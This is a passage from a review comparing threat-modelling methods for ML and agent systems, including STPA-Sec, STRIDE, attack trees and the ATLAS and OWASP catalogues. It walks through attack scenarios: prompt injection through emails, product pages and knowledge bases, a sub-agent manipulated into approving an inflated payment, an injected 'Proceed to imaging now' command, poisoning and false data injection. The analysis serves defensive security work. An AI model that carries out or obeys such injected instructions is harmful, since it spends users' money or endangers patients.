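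*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures behind the criticism, from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on traditional cyber red teaming. The red team exploited an AI component in every AI paper and in none of the cyber papers. Papers are probably classed as AI red teaming because they attack AI, so the first figure is not very striking. It matters more that the AI papers reported no scanning of the system for weaknesses and no exploitation of ordinary software, because an intruder who finds an open server has no need for prompt injection.

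Sinha and colleagues give jailbreak research as another example. A jailbreak makes a model produce content that its safety rules forbid, but critics have pointed out that an attacker could sometimes find the same content with a web search. In those cases, a high success rate is weak evidence of harm.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), who are outside the institute, make the same criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that current red teaming looks for flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. They want red teams to examine both the model and the whole life of the system, from the first decision to use AI through to retirement.

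Published papers may exaggerate the problem. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, models made up only 24% of what Microsoft's AI red team had tested since 2021. The rest were apps and features, plugins, and copilots. For those products, the testers had the surrounding software to test as well, though they may still have attacked only the model inside it.

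The drone attackers looked beyond the model. Of the 20 named attacks, only prompt injection and memory poisoning clearly target the language model. Three more are meant to cause image misclassification: the patches, the false-alert images and the attack on majority voting. The other 15 mostly target sensors, radio, flight and the operator.

It is harder to say whether STPA-Sec caused this. Drones have many parts that aren't AI, and anyone who knows about drones will think of jamming. The attackers were also looking for attacks that would work on many possible designs, which would discourage them from studying one particular model. And Walsh and colleagues cite the criticism, so the people involved may well have known what they were supposed to avoid. We can't separate these explanations without a second group of attackers who worked without STPA-Sec.

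Attackers can also look beyond the model without looking at the whole system. Radio jamming, for example, has nothing to do with AI but still attacks a single component. The decoys are better evidence for the claim, because to find them the attackers had to consider when a drone leaves its route and what it then stops watching. STPA-Sec prompts that kind of question. Sinha and colleagues instead propose bringing AI and cyber red teams together and giving them explicit profiles of likely attackers, which might also have led to the decoys.

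### STPA-Sec on both sides

Neither team used STRIDE, attack trees or ATLAS, which Walsh and colleagues mention only as a framework that red teams have used on AI systems. The exercise therefore shows where one STPA-Sec analysis had gaps but cannot rank the methods. The defenders' 10 out of 21 is a kind of recall (about 48%), but the reference list came from people using nearly the same method.

Both teams may also have missed a well-known attack, the poisoning of training data. Walsh and colleagues introduce their work with three kinds of attack that AI makes possible: prompt injection, adversarial patches and poisoned training data. The first two are among the 20 named attacks, but poisoning is not, though it could be the unnamed one. The likely reason is that the defenders' control structure and the attackers' conceptual version both show the swarm in operation, with no one collecting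 data or training the vision model. Ghosh's analysis has the same gap. An analyst going through ATLAS would at least have come across an entry on poisoning, whether or not the diagram showed training.

The 11 surprises are also weaker evidence against STPA-Sec than they may appear. The attackers found them with a version of STPA-Sec, so the method can lead people to them. The defenders may have missed them because they had less time or different experience, or because it is easier to think of attacks when playing the attacker.

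## What STRIDE, attack trees and attack catalogues find on ML and agent systems

The drone wargame tested STPA-Sec but not STRIDE, attack trees or attack catalogues. Other researchers have used one or more of these methods on ML and agent systems without STPA-Sec. Their studies show what the methods catch and miss, but not how STPA-Sec would have done on the same systems.

### STRIDE on two healthcare systems

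*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE per element to a system that monitors patients at home. Sensors measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A phone sends the readings to a hospital, where a model makes predictions for the medical staff. The hospital trains the model itself, so the data-flow diagram covers data preparation, training, tuning and monitoring as well as the model in use. Of the 39 elements in the diagram, 14 are ML parts.

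They found 18 threats to these parts. Eight are adversarial, meaning that they target the model or its data, and ten are conventional. These are some of the attacks they name:

| Part | Attack | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data on its way to training | Poisoning | Adversarial |
| Process that prepares the data | Poisoning | Adversarial |
| Query to the model | Evasion: small changes to a patient's data cause a wrong prediction | Adversarial |
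| Query to the model | Flood of requests | Conventional |
| Prediction | Membership inference: the attacker works out whether someone's record was in the training data | Adversarial |
| Model registry (the store of trained models) | Altering the model | Adversarial |
| Model registry | Swapping the model for a malicious one | Conventional |

All of these are attacks on components. Poisoning appears twice, but it is missing from Ghosh's two analyses and from the 20 named attacks on the drone swarm. Jaal and Bahsi's diagram probably explains this better than STRIDE does, because they drew the training process and the data going into it and so had to consider attacks on both.

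Jaal and Bahsi notice links between attacks. For instance, an attacker who eavesdrops on queries and predictions can use them to build a copy of the model, then use the copy to prepare an evasion attack. But they list threats by element, so eavesdropping and evasion are separate entries.

Their most useful finding concerns how to draw the model. An earlier study of mobile health systems drew it as an outside party, and they point out that this hides important threats. The shape determines which of the six types the analyst checks:

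| Model drawn as | Types to check | What the analyst may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | Someone alters or steals the model |
| Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone impersonates a component that the model trusts, or the model gains privileges |
| Process | All six | – |

Jaal and Bahsi drew their model registry as a data store. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew a language model as a process to include spoofing and elevation of privilege. Both choices are sensible, and Jaal and Bahsi found no common practice in earlier work, so two competent STRIDE teams could list quite different threats for the same model.

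Trust boundaries have a similar effect. Jaal and Bahsi skip any data flow that stays inside one boundary, including the one that carries the trained model from training to tuning, where an insider could swap it. Four experts reviewed the results and agreed that the threats were relevant, but one raised insider threats, another wanted more on privilege escalation and rogue employees, and a third mentioned backdoor attacks. Jaal and Bahsi reply that these aren't specific to ML, though they concede that insiders and privilege escalation deserve another look. STRIDE already includes elevation of privilege for each of the four ML processes, so at least that gap comes from how they used the method.

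Nagaraja and Bahsi study a medical chatbot that plans tasks, looks up health records, and consults outside translators and knowledge bases. Their diagram has five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows. That makes up to 167 cells, almost four times as many as for the refund agent, although the trust boundaries remove some. They publish the analysis of one element of each type.

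They found prompt injection in both the flow from the user to the web application and the language model, and classed it as tampering both times. They think finding it twice helps, because a security team can filter the input to the web application while data scientists train the model to refuse bad instructions.

However, STRIDE probably didn't lead them to prompt injection. Before going through the cells, they compiled a list of attacks from MITRE ATLAS, conventional security and the Top 10 for LLM applications by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. They already knew about prompt injection and only had to decide where it belonged. The study is therefore evidence about STRIDE combined with two catalogues, and offers little evidence about what people would find using STRIDE alone.

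Before they started, they also excluded training-data poisoning, which they left to the model's supplier, and over-reliance on the model's output, because they assumed the output was trustworthy. An analyst who made the same assumption about the refund agent could not have found the misled approver with any method.

### STRIDE-AI and PHANTOM-B

STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani developed in the early 2020s, adapts STRIDE to ML. The analyst first uses a technique from safety engineering to work out how each ML asset could fail, then sorts the failures into the six STRIDE types. The types therefore classify problems that the analyst has already found. Jaal and Bahsi consider the approach too complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering, and they find it unclear how the threats relate to the diagram. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) considered STRIDE-AI for a comparison in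 *Beyond the Mandate* but found no public materials that would let them reproduce its analyses.

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) instead proposes a separate mnemonic for language models. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Several of these are not attacks. For example, a biased model can harm a job applicant without an attacker.

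His main reason is that STRIDE may not always reveal the threats specific to language models. He also argues that a tool made for finding these threats can do it better. He would still apply STRIDE to the whole system, including the language model, and use PHANTOM-B for the parts that call or run the model.

Shostack intends the eight items as prompts and warns that a specific threat may not fit neatly under any of them. Analysts can therefore ask how someone could carry out a prompt injection without first arguing about whether it is tampering or elevation of privilege. In his hypothetical example, the model in an expense system reads a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve expenses that broke the rules. The model may then approve a stay at the Ritz if nothing else checks the claim.

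On the refund agent, PHANTOM-B would probably help an analyst find two of the main problems. Its first item leads to the white text in an email, and over-reliance leads to the misled approver. The five-lamp case is harder to find because the model makes no mistake, and the payment tool, where the total is missing, is outside the part of the system that PHANTOM-B covers. An analyst could file the case under missing security engineering, but Shostack calls that item a catch-all, and it wouldn't direct the analyst to add up refunds. He reports no trial of the mnemonic with analysts.

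### STRIDE-GPT against a list of payment threats

Aviv and colleagues come closest to a measured comparison. They studied the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The signatures reveal any later change to a mandate, but they don't protect the product pages, messages and tool results that an agent reads before anyone signs.

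An analysis using MAESTRO, a framework for multi-agent systems, found 48 threats across five ways of deploying AP2. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying models up to the interactions between agents.

They then checked how many of these STRIDE-GPT would find. STRIDE-GPT uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis from a description of a system. They ran it once for each deployment, using GPT-5.3, and kept MAESTRO's terms and their own threats out of the descriptions. The five runs produced 124 rows, each describing one threat.

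A different model, GPT-5.5, compared each of the 48 threats with all the rows. Several rows could count together towards one threat. The verdicts were:

- **Full:** the rows cover the affected part, what goes wrong, the effect on security and any relevant conditions of the deployment.
- **Partial:** the rows cover the core failure and its effect but miss or blur at least one detail specific to AP2.
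- **None:** no row or combination of rows leads to the threat.

| Family of threats | Example | Full | Partial | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | A merchant's text steers the agent before signing | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing | A thief uses a stolen signing key | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | A tool server contains malicious code | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
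| State binding | Someone reuses a mandate for another payment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | A marketplace hides which seller was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

The paper gives only counts of the missed threats, so the examples illustrate the families rather than specific misses. STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partly, 19 of them fully. It did best on authority spoofing, as might be expected, since spoofing is one of STRIDE's six threat types. Its weaker result on accountability is more surprising, since repudiation is also one of the six, but that family has only seven threats, so one or two different verdicts would change the result noticeably.

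STRIDE-GPT found nothing new. All 124 rows matched at least one of the 48 threats.

The two-thirds figure is recall against a list produced with MAESTRO, so MAESTRO's own recall is 100% by construction. The absence of new threats is better evidence for the MAESTRO list, because STRIDE-GPT could have found threats missing from it. But a row counted as matched if it supported any part of any entry, so the comparison would have missed a new detail in a familiar threat.

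The number of misses may be too high. Aviv and colleagues checked every full and partial match by hand and changed one of the 32, but they didn't review the 16 verdicts of "none" in the same way. Two outside annotators examined those 16 threats and concluded that all were valid and distinct from the matched ones. But they didn't receive STRIDE-GPT's rows, so they couldn't have noticed a match the judging model had overlooked.

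A second run for each deployment might also have found some of the 16. No human used STRIDE in this study, so the result depends on GPT-5.3's knowledge of payments and agents as well as on the method.

Matching threats one at a time can also miss attacks that combine several steps. In one attack that Aviv and colleagues built on a test system, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. One of its sub-agents is supposed to object if the authorisation goes beyond the request, but an update to its instructions now lets it accept a deviation that the context seems to justify. The merchant's product page says that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the merchant's quote tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The sub-agent doesn't object, the user trusts the lack of a warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every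 signature valid.

This is a system-level scenario, because the merchant's text would do little harm if the sub-agent still enforced the original rule. The comparison counts it as three separate threats: the changed instructions, the misleading page and the manipulated quote. STRIDE-GPT could get full marks for all three without explaining how they combine, so the study can't show whether STRIDE leads to such scenarios.

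### An attack tree for a medical chatbot

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) returned to their medical chatbot because they were dissatisfied with threat lists like their earlier one. They write that threats found component by component are usually too vague to rate, since the analyst doesn't record how each one leads to harm. They used attack trees to fill in the steps from threat to harm.

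They chose three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access. They publish the attack tree for the first goal. Its five main branches are prompt injection, poorly managed sessions, errors in the orchestrator (the software that plans and assigns tasks), tampering with the model, and interception of the web session.

One of the risks they derive from the tree is that the system carries out a procedure nobody authorised. In simplified form, an attack could look like this:

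- Have the system carry out an unauthorised scan (AND)
  - Get access to the chatbot's input (OR)
    - Hijack a user's account
    - Use a leaked access key
    - Intercept the connection
  - Inject an instruction such as "Proceed to imaging now" (OR)
    - Type it directly
    - Hide it in a knowledge base that the chatbot consults
  - Make the orchestrator skip the approval step

The first step is conventional hacking, the second is prompt injection, and the third is conventional again if the attacker has broken into the orchestrator. The scan goes ahead because the software that receives the model's output doesn't check it, and the patient gets an unnecessary dose of radiation. This is a system-level scenario, so an analyst who chooses a suitable goal can express such scenarios in an attack tree.

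Nagaraja and Bahsi give this risk a score of 12 by multiplying a likelihood of 3 by an impact of 4, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They rate the likelihood of prompt injection at 4, and that of manipulating the orchestrator at 2 for outsiders and 3 for insiders. If an outsider has to do both, the combination can't be more likely than the harder step, so the likelihood should be at most 2 and the score at most 8. A score of 12 makes more sense for an insider, or for a system whose orchestrator is so weak that the injected instruction is enough.

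Training-data poisoning was missing from the 2025 analysis. It appears in this tree because Nagaraja and Bahsi changed their assumptions to allow for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), not because they switched to attack trees. Poisoning is an AND node because it requires access to the training data, a model that the hospital still retrains, and weak filtering of the data.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses the same three goals and adds defences to the trees. Each defence is attached to a particular step, so an engineer can follow the remaining branches to see whether the attacker can still reach the root.

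None of this shows that attack trees help people discover attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the threats in their tree from their earlier work with STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP. Jaal and Bahsi had already pointed out that a tree includes no model of the system and no systematic way to find threats, though they consider trees good for presenting scenarios. Doctors and security experts also still need to check the medical tree, and Nagaraja and Bahsi plan this as future work.

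### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) measured how much guidance published frameworks offer on attacks against groups of cooperating agents. They had a generative model propose about 1,700 threats and a professional with a certificate in agent systems review them. They organised the material into 193 main items and scored 16 frameworks on each, where 1 means minimal guidance, 2 moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 a direct and specific remedy. An item counts as covered if it scores at least 2.

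OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a set of documents that includes a top-ten list for agents and material on MAESTRO, came first with 65.3%. ATLAS got 52.8%. Both figures include indirect guidance and are less impressive without it, since only 14.5% of the items got a 3 for OWASP and 9.8% for ATLAS. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe any of the 16 as based on STRIDE, so the study has no score for STRIDE.

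Across all the frameworks, the average score was lowest for non-determinism (1.231), which covers problems that arise because an agent may act differently each time. Data leakage was next lowest (1.340). ATLAS had the highest average scores of any framework for exploitation of trust between agents (2.09) and workflow architecture (2.06).

The summary at the start of the paper mistakenly states that no framework covers a majority of any category. One framework covers 65.3% of all the items, so it must cover more than half of at least one category.

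The ATLAS score is also somewhat dated, since Nguyen and colleagues describe a version with 14 tactics that predates the 2026.07 release. The scores measure only what a document contains, and an analyst can have a document that covers an item and still fail to connect that item with the system being analysed.

Some of the 193 items are system-level scenarios. In one, a human approves "Update customer record" without realising that the agent will directly change a production database. In another, an attacker submits a risky request on a Friday, and a two-hour timeout lets it through before anyone is back on Monday. This closely resembles the moderated website case, in which a timer published the harmful post. A list can therefore include attacks that depend on interactions, provided that someone has thought of them.

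### Known attacks and the analyst's expertise

The standard objection to catalogues is that they contain only known attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi give a concrete example. When they compared ATLAS with OWASP's list for language models in October 2024, three of OWASP's ten entries had no direct equivalent in ATLAS:

- insecure output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it;
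- excessive agency, where the model has more power than it should;
- over-reliance on what the model produces.

These are serious omissions for anyone analysing an agent.

OWASP's lists for language models and for agents also do not cover attacks that combine several tools, according to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which examines threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An analyst could check each entry against each tool and still miss a harmful sequence of calls.

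Defenders of catalogues reply that the publishers update them from incidents and research, which is true of ATLAS. Nguyen and colleagues count 19 new techniques in its spring 2025 release, and its case studies include a hijacked financial transaction in a company's AI assistant and a prompt that copies itself from one system to another. Updates help later analysts but come too late to protect the first victims of a new technique.

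The objection also partly applies to STRIDE and attack trees. The STRIDE analysis of the medical chatbot took prompt injection from ATLAS and OWASP, and the attack tree took its threats from the same sources. STRIDE-GPT depends on what a language model learned in training. Analysts are unlikely to learn of an attack technique from a data-flow diagram, but a diagram or tree can help them find a new place or combination in which someone could use a known technique.

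STRIDE works well for labelling new attacks, which helps organise a list of threats, but someone must find the threats first. *MCP-38* (2026) describes 38 threats to MCP, and according to *MCPThreatHive*, each has a primary STRIDE category. By contrast, *MCP-38* reports that a "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour, falls under several of OWASP's categories for agents but matches none precisely.

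The other common defence is that a catalogue requires less expertise, because recognising an attack is easier than inventing one. Whether that holds depends heavily on the catalogue. Shostack rates ATLAS as high effort to learn and to use. He rates OWASP's list for language models as low effort to learn and medium effort to use, and his own PHANTOM-B as low on both. He has an obvious interest in that comparison, but ATLAS's 170 techniques are plainly more work than OWASP's list of ten.

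Short lists are easier to use partly because they leave more for the analyst to work out. For example, "excessive agency" clearly applies to a refund agent that can pay out money on its own, but a beginner who ticks that entry still has to think of the split claim.

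## What STPA-Sec leaves out and how combined procedures fill it

STPA-Sec includes no list of attacks, so an analyst of the refund agent has to learn about white text in emails from another source. Several groups ran into this problem when analysing ships, cars and power grids, and some tried to fix it by adding STRIDE or a data-flow model. Their analyses mostly don't cover ML, so deciding which gaps would also appear in an ML system requires some argument.

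### Seventeen entries for one ballast pump

Sahay and colleagues analysed a model of a ship's ballast system, which pumps water into and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced. In the model, a bridge controller collects navigation data and instructs an engine controller, which starts the ballast pump. They applied STPA-Sec to one command, "start pump", and listed 17 unsafe control actions. With STRIDE, they checked three components (the two controllers and the ballast tank's computer) for six threat types each, which gave 18 rows.

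Most of the 17 entries are not unsafe commands but reasons why a command might go wrong:

| Kind of entry | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command | Wrong water level or velocity; start when not required; too long; too short; too early or too late | 5 |
| Cause | Wrong parameters from the bridge; no command from the bridge; broken pump; network failure; congested channel; delayed feedback | 6 |
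| Cause, listed under both "performed" and "not performed" | Engine controller compromised by a human in the loop, by a component failure or by an outside hacker | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The mixture leads to a mistake later in the analysis. To address the entry on network failure, Sahay and colleagues propose that the engine controller must not start the pump without water-level data from the bridge. But in that entry the command never reaches the tank, so a rule about when to send it can't help. The entries for a command not given also never describe a situation in which the ship needs the pump. An entry such as "no start command when the ship is listing" would have given the analyst a specific situation to protect against.

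The analysis by Sahay and colleagues goes no further than the entry "Compromised by an outside hacker". They conclude that finding out how someone could compromise the engine controller requires separate threat modelling of that component. This limit partly reflects how far they took the method, since STPA-Sec has a later step for explaining such entries and they print no worked loss scenarios. But the usual prompts for that step concern the control loop (wrong feedback, a delayed command), and an analyst could answer all of them without naming an attack technique.

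STRIDE took them a little further. For the ballast computer, they describe a service engineer who plugs in an infected USB stick. For spoofing of the engine controller, they write only that the attacker would have to be on board or get through several other systems first, and they admit that it's hard to see how the spoofing would happen. STRIDE gave them a type of attack and a target, but they still had to work out the route from what they knew about ships.

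This gap should carry over to ML systems and may well be wider there. An analyst can look for a hacked engine controller by checking its software. But a printed patch can fool a vision model without changing the model, so an analyst looking for compromised controllers has no reason to record the attack.

### Leaks that don't affect control

The second gap is confidentiality. None of the six losses on the ship concerns information. Two of the five hazards, which are nearly identical, concern uncontrolled transmission of data, but starting a pump can't cause either, so no entry leads to them. STRIDE has a row for information disclosure on each component, so Sahay and colleagues had to consider leaks. They gave all three rows the lowest risk rating, because a leak would neither disturb the ship nor help an attacker much. Considering leaks therefore hardly changed the result for this ship.

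*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, 2021), the published version of the paper on Bluetooth car keys, gives two reasons why STPA-Sec analysts overlook leaks. Analysts consider what a command does but not the channel that carries it, and they leave out anything that plays no part in control. When a car requests a software update, for instance, the analyst considers whether the car might accept an illegal request, but may overlook an eavesdropper because listening in doesn't affect the update.

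The same article also contains evidence that the gap is easy to narrow. In its STPA-Sec table, a phone registers successfully but leaks the account name and password, and one listed cause is that someone eavesdrops on the connection and decrypts the data. The table includes this case because "sensitive information is leaked" was already on the list of vulnerabilities. Yu had used confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts for that list, and both the original and the adapted analysis started from it. Including an entry about information at the start of the analysis therefore provides much of the remedy.

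That line matters more for ML systems than it did for the ship, because training records and trained models are worth stealing. It was enough to find the refund agent's leaking reply, since sending a reply is a command, but it probably isn't enough to find membership inference. In that attack, the attacker sends ordinary queries and the model answers each one as designed, so no single answer looks unsafe. An analyst would have to know about the technique, and a catalogue is the obvious place to learn about it.

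### Software updates and an autonomous boat

STPA-Sec looks strongest at analysing organisations. Lee and Madnick (2021), in *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, applied "cybersafety", a close relative of STPA-Sec, to wireless software updates for a fleet of self-driving taxis. They compared it with CHASSIS, a method based on use cases and diagrams of the messages that parts of a system exchange. Using cybersafety, they identified 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the operator's management issues no safety policy before the service starts. In another, a supplier sends an update too late after someone discovers a vulnerability.

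Lee and Madnick conclude that cybersafety identified additional hazards and more effective requirements, especially where people and organisations interact. They recommend CHASSIS as a supplement for tracking information through its life cycle. They checked the recommendations from both methods against a past hack of a vehicle system and judged that the cybersafety recommendations would probably have reduced the risk. However, they developed cybersafety themselves, and it is easier to pass a check against a known incident than to predict a new one.

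The organisational findings should carry over to ML, because a fleet operator can send out a new vision model the same way as any other software. The model can arrive late, or come from someone with no right to send it. But the "unauthorised software" entry on the list of unsafe actions doesn't cover an authorised model trained on poisoned data, because that model comes from the right supplier, on time, with a valid signature.

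In STPA-Sec, analysts usually consider attackers only when they look for causes, after the safety analysis. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) questioned this order in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, a study of an autonomous boat. They identified more safety risks when they did the security analysis first. They also tried several kinds of threat modelling alongside STPA-Sec, and the kind based on data-flow diagrams worked best. Yu cites the study as evidence that STPA-Sec alone can overlook essential security issues.

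The order probably has this effect because attacks suggest dangerous states that ordinary failures rarely produce. If so, the effect should be at least as large with ML. Few engineers thinking about dirt on a lens would expect a model to classify a pedestrian as empty road, but someone who has read about adversarial patches would consider that possibility.

### STRIDE as a prompt for causes

Sahay and colleagues suggest feeding STRIDE threats into STPA-Sec, but their worked example feeds them into CORAS instead. Kaneko, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Threat analysis using STRIDE with STAMP/STPA*, show how the combination with STPA-Sec would work. Their system is a microgrid, a local power network that can connect to the wider grid. Its speed controller receives measurements from both networks and sends a target value to the controller of the generator's engine. The procedure is:

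1. List the losses and hazards as usual, and add threats such as theft of control information.
2. Draw the control structure and find the unsafe commands. They picked one in which the speed controller sends a value outside the operating range.
3. Go through the STRIDE types and, for each one, look for a way an attacker could cause that command.
4. Write down a countermeasure for each answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the device that will do the job, in this case a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer.

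The STRIDE category "spoofing" led Kaneko and colleagues to consider a measuring unit on the wider grid posing as the local one, and "tampering" led them to an attacker who replaces the speed controller's software. For the Raspberry Pi, the same categories produced more concrete answers, such as badly configured user accounts and stolen encryption keys. They point out that analysing the controller before the hardware can change the choice of hardware, because engineers may decide against a Raspberry Pi if the controller needs strong authentication.

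They report seven causes for the speed controller and six for the Raspberry Pi. The speed controller's table has only five rows, since repudiation didn't apply, but the denial-of-service row contains three scenarios, which may explain the seven. The elevation-of-privilege row repeats two countermeasures against floods of traffic instead of giving a threat.

These counts don't measure what STRIDE added to plain STPA-Sec. Kaneko and colleagues compared the seven causes they found with zero from STPA-SafeSec, a different extension that includes no security analysis at that level. They judged plain STPA-Sec by its published procedure and did not run it on the microgrid.

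Their "information disclosure" row also shows a limit of this remedy. It describes a leak of the speed controller's feedback signal, which may be a problem but doesn't explain why the controller would send a value outside the range. STRIDE at the cause stage can only properly find leaks if an earlier step has identified an action that leaks something. Their list of threats included stolen control information, but they had not linked it to the command they chose to analyse.

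Other groups have also combined STPA with STRIDE. De Souza, César and colleagues (2020), in *Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios*, applied the combination to one example and judged the analysis more complete. Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata (2025), in *Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE*, used it in a workflow for finding requirements that conflict with or reinforce each other. For example, a requirement that a machine authenticate every command could conflict with a requirement that it obey an emergency stop immediately.

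For an ML system, STRIDE is more useful here than as a checklist for each element. An analyst asking what could make the refund agent write a false summary can use "spoofing" to think of text disguised as an instruction from the shop, without having to decide whether it counts as spoofing.

### From 21 loss scenarios to 246 attack paths

Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2023) automated the step from causes to attacks in *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis Using a Model-Based Methodology*. They modelled Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, by reading its code, and identified four hazards and 21 STPA loss scenarios. In one scenario, the planning software sends the control software a wrong trajectory, and the car gets too close to something.

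The scenario determines what to protect: both programs, the message between them and the hardware they run on. The trajectory is wrong rather than missing, so the concern is integrity rather than availability. An analyst can then use STRIDE to find types of attack on integrity, such as tampering with the programs. Finally, a tool searches the model for routes an attacker could take. It covers two kinds of attacker, one who gets in through a sensor or another public interface and one who intercepts messages inside the car.

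The tool found 246 attack paths, nearly 12 per loss scenario, and some of the potential attacks were new to the literature. Dantas and colleagues can also guarantee that the security analysis covers every listed loss scenario, but not threats that the list omits. They note that a safety analysis can't identify confidentiality threats, because a leak does no safety-related damage. The two attackers they consider also act on a car that is already running, so the tool can't find training-data poisoning.

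This is the clearest example of what a combined procedure adds. An engineer can use the 21 scenarios to see which messages matter, and the paths to see how an attacker could reach them. But 246 paths are a lot to review, and the number depends on how finely the model divides the car.

### Following the data instead of the commands

The extension in the two papers on car keys replaces STPA-Sec's control structure. Yu keeps the four steps but draws the system as functions that process data, such as "encrypt" or "transmit", with arrows for the data that passes between them. For each function, the analyst considers whether it might not run, might run in a way that causes a vulnerability, or might take too long. The analyst then looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, its computing resources and its links.

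An attacker could, for example, bypass the function the phone uses to encrypt data for the server, so that the function falsely reports success. The attacker could also swap the key for a forged one, alter the algorithm or slow the function down until the exchange times out. The article lists four insecure behaviours and six causes for this function. For plain STPA-Sec, it prints one command, the phone's registration at the server, with two insecure versions and seven causes.

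The printed samples therefore show that the data-flow version finds different detail, but not that it finds more. One cause in the STPA-Sec analysis is that someone maliciously modifies the phone's software. Yu matches this to three causes in the data-flow analysis: the bypassed function, the forged key and the altered algorithm. Conversely, one fault in a shared function can affect several commands, including registering, logging in and locking the door. An engineer fixing the encryption needs the specific causes, while an engineer deciding what happens when a driver can't lock the car needs to know which commands are affected.

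In an earlier paper, from 2020, Yu and colleagues made the stronger claim that the new method covered every STPA-Sec scenario for the car key and found some that STPA-Sec could not. Their example was an attacker who ties up the processor so that a function runs late. But STPA-Sec has a prompt for late commands, and a busy processor is an ordinary cause of them. The 2021 article drops the claim and calls the method a complement to STPA-Sec. The same people ran both analyses, and they planned experiments with other groups of analysts.

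The idea suits ML well because much of an ML system is data processing. An analyst who draws "label the images" and "train the model" as functions has to consider what could be wrong with their inputs, and so comes to poisoning as a threat. But the ready-made list of functions mostly covers communication and encryption, so the analyst would have to add labelling and training. The extension would help little with the five lamps, because none of its prompts about a function would lead the analyst to add up five payments.

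### Attacks on an insulin calculator

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, combined STPA-Sec with vulnerability data to analyse devices that contain ML. They were concerned about false data injection, in which an attacker feeds bad readings to a device's model through something connected to the device, without tampering with the device itself. In an earlier manual review, they found 11 of 15 ML-enabled devices susceptible to this attack, with possible harm ranging from loss of vision to death.

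In the first step of the procedure, the analyst adapts a template control structure to the device and uses two questionnaires to identify the technology in each connected part, such as the operating system and the wireless protocol. Software then searches for research on attacks against the type of machine-learning model in use, for entries on the connected parts in CVE (a public register of software vulnerabilities), and for recalls and accident reports from the US Food and Drug Administration. Finally, a language model receives the system description, the data flow, one attack on the machine-learning model, one connected part and one vulnerability, and writes the steps of an attack.

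The main worked case is d-Nav, which calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The hazard is dangerously low blood sugar, and the unsafe command is to inject too much insulin. Mitra and colleagues assume that the patient's Wi-Fi router has a known, unpatched flaw. The language model wrote an attack scenario with nine steps. The attacker finds the patient's network, breaks into the router, gets between the glucose meter and the cloud server, reads the data and alters it. A model inversion attack, which extracts private details from the prediction model, helps the attacker choose a harmful false reading. The prediction model then makes a wrong prediction, the calculator recommends too much insulin, and the patient receives it.

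This scenario is more specific than the one for the ship, "engine controller compromised by an outside hacker". The engineer now has a particular router flaw to warn patients about and a particular connection to protect. The scenario also traces the attack from the flaw to the patient.

It is less impressive as a discovery, because the analyst had already supplied the attack on the model, the target and the flaw, and the language model only had to connect them. The last three of the nine steps describe how the system reacts, and two of the others are out of order, since the attacker alters the reading in step five and works out what it should be in step six. More importantly, none of the steps mentions a missing safeguard, such as an upper limit on the dose. Mitra and colleagues generate the steps without regard to existing safety margins and leave engineers to discard attacks that the device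 already prevents. An STPA-Sec analyst would normally want to know why the calculator passes on a dangerous dose, because the manufacturer can change that for every router at once.

The results also don't show how much the combination adds. Mitra and colleagues did not run plain STPA-Sec or a rival method on the same devices, and they report no attempt to carry out the attack on d-Nav. They tested the search for attacks on ML models with five devices and found relevant attacks for four. The procedure covers only false data given to a trained model, so it again leaves out poisoned training data.

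ATLAS could replace CVE in this procedure. CVE entries describe flaws in particular products, which suits a router, while ATLAS describes techniques that work against many models. For the refund agent, the analyst would start from "the approver approves a refund that the shop does not owe", take "the summary is false" as the cause, and search ATLAS for ways to make it false. The entries on triggered prompt injection and trusted output fit. The analyst would then have to add the design flaw, which ATLAS doesn't cover.

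### An order of work

These studies support the following order for an ML system. Like the combined method in Ghosh's dissertation, it starts with STPA-Sec, but it adds a catalogue and attack trees.

1. List the losses, with at least one about information. For ML, this should cover personal data, the training data and the model itself.
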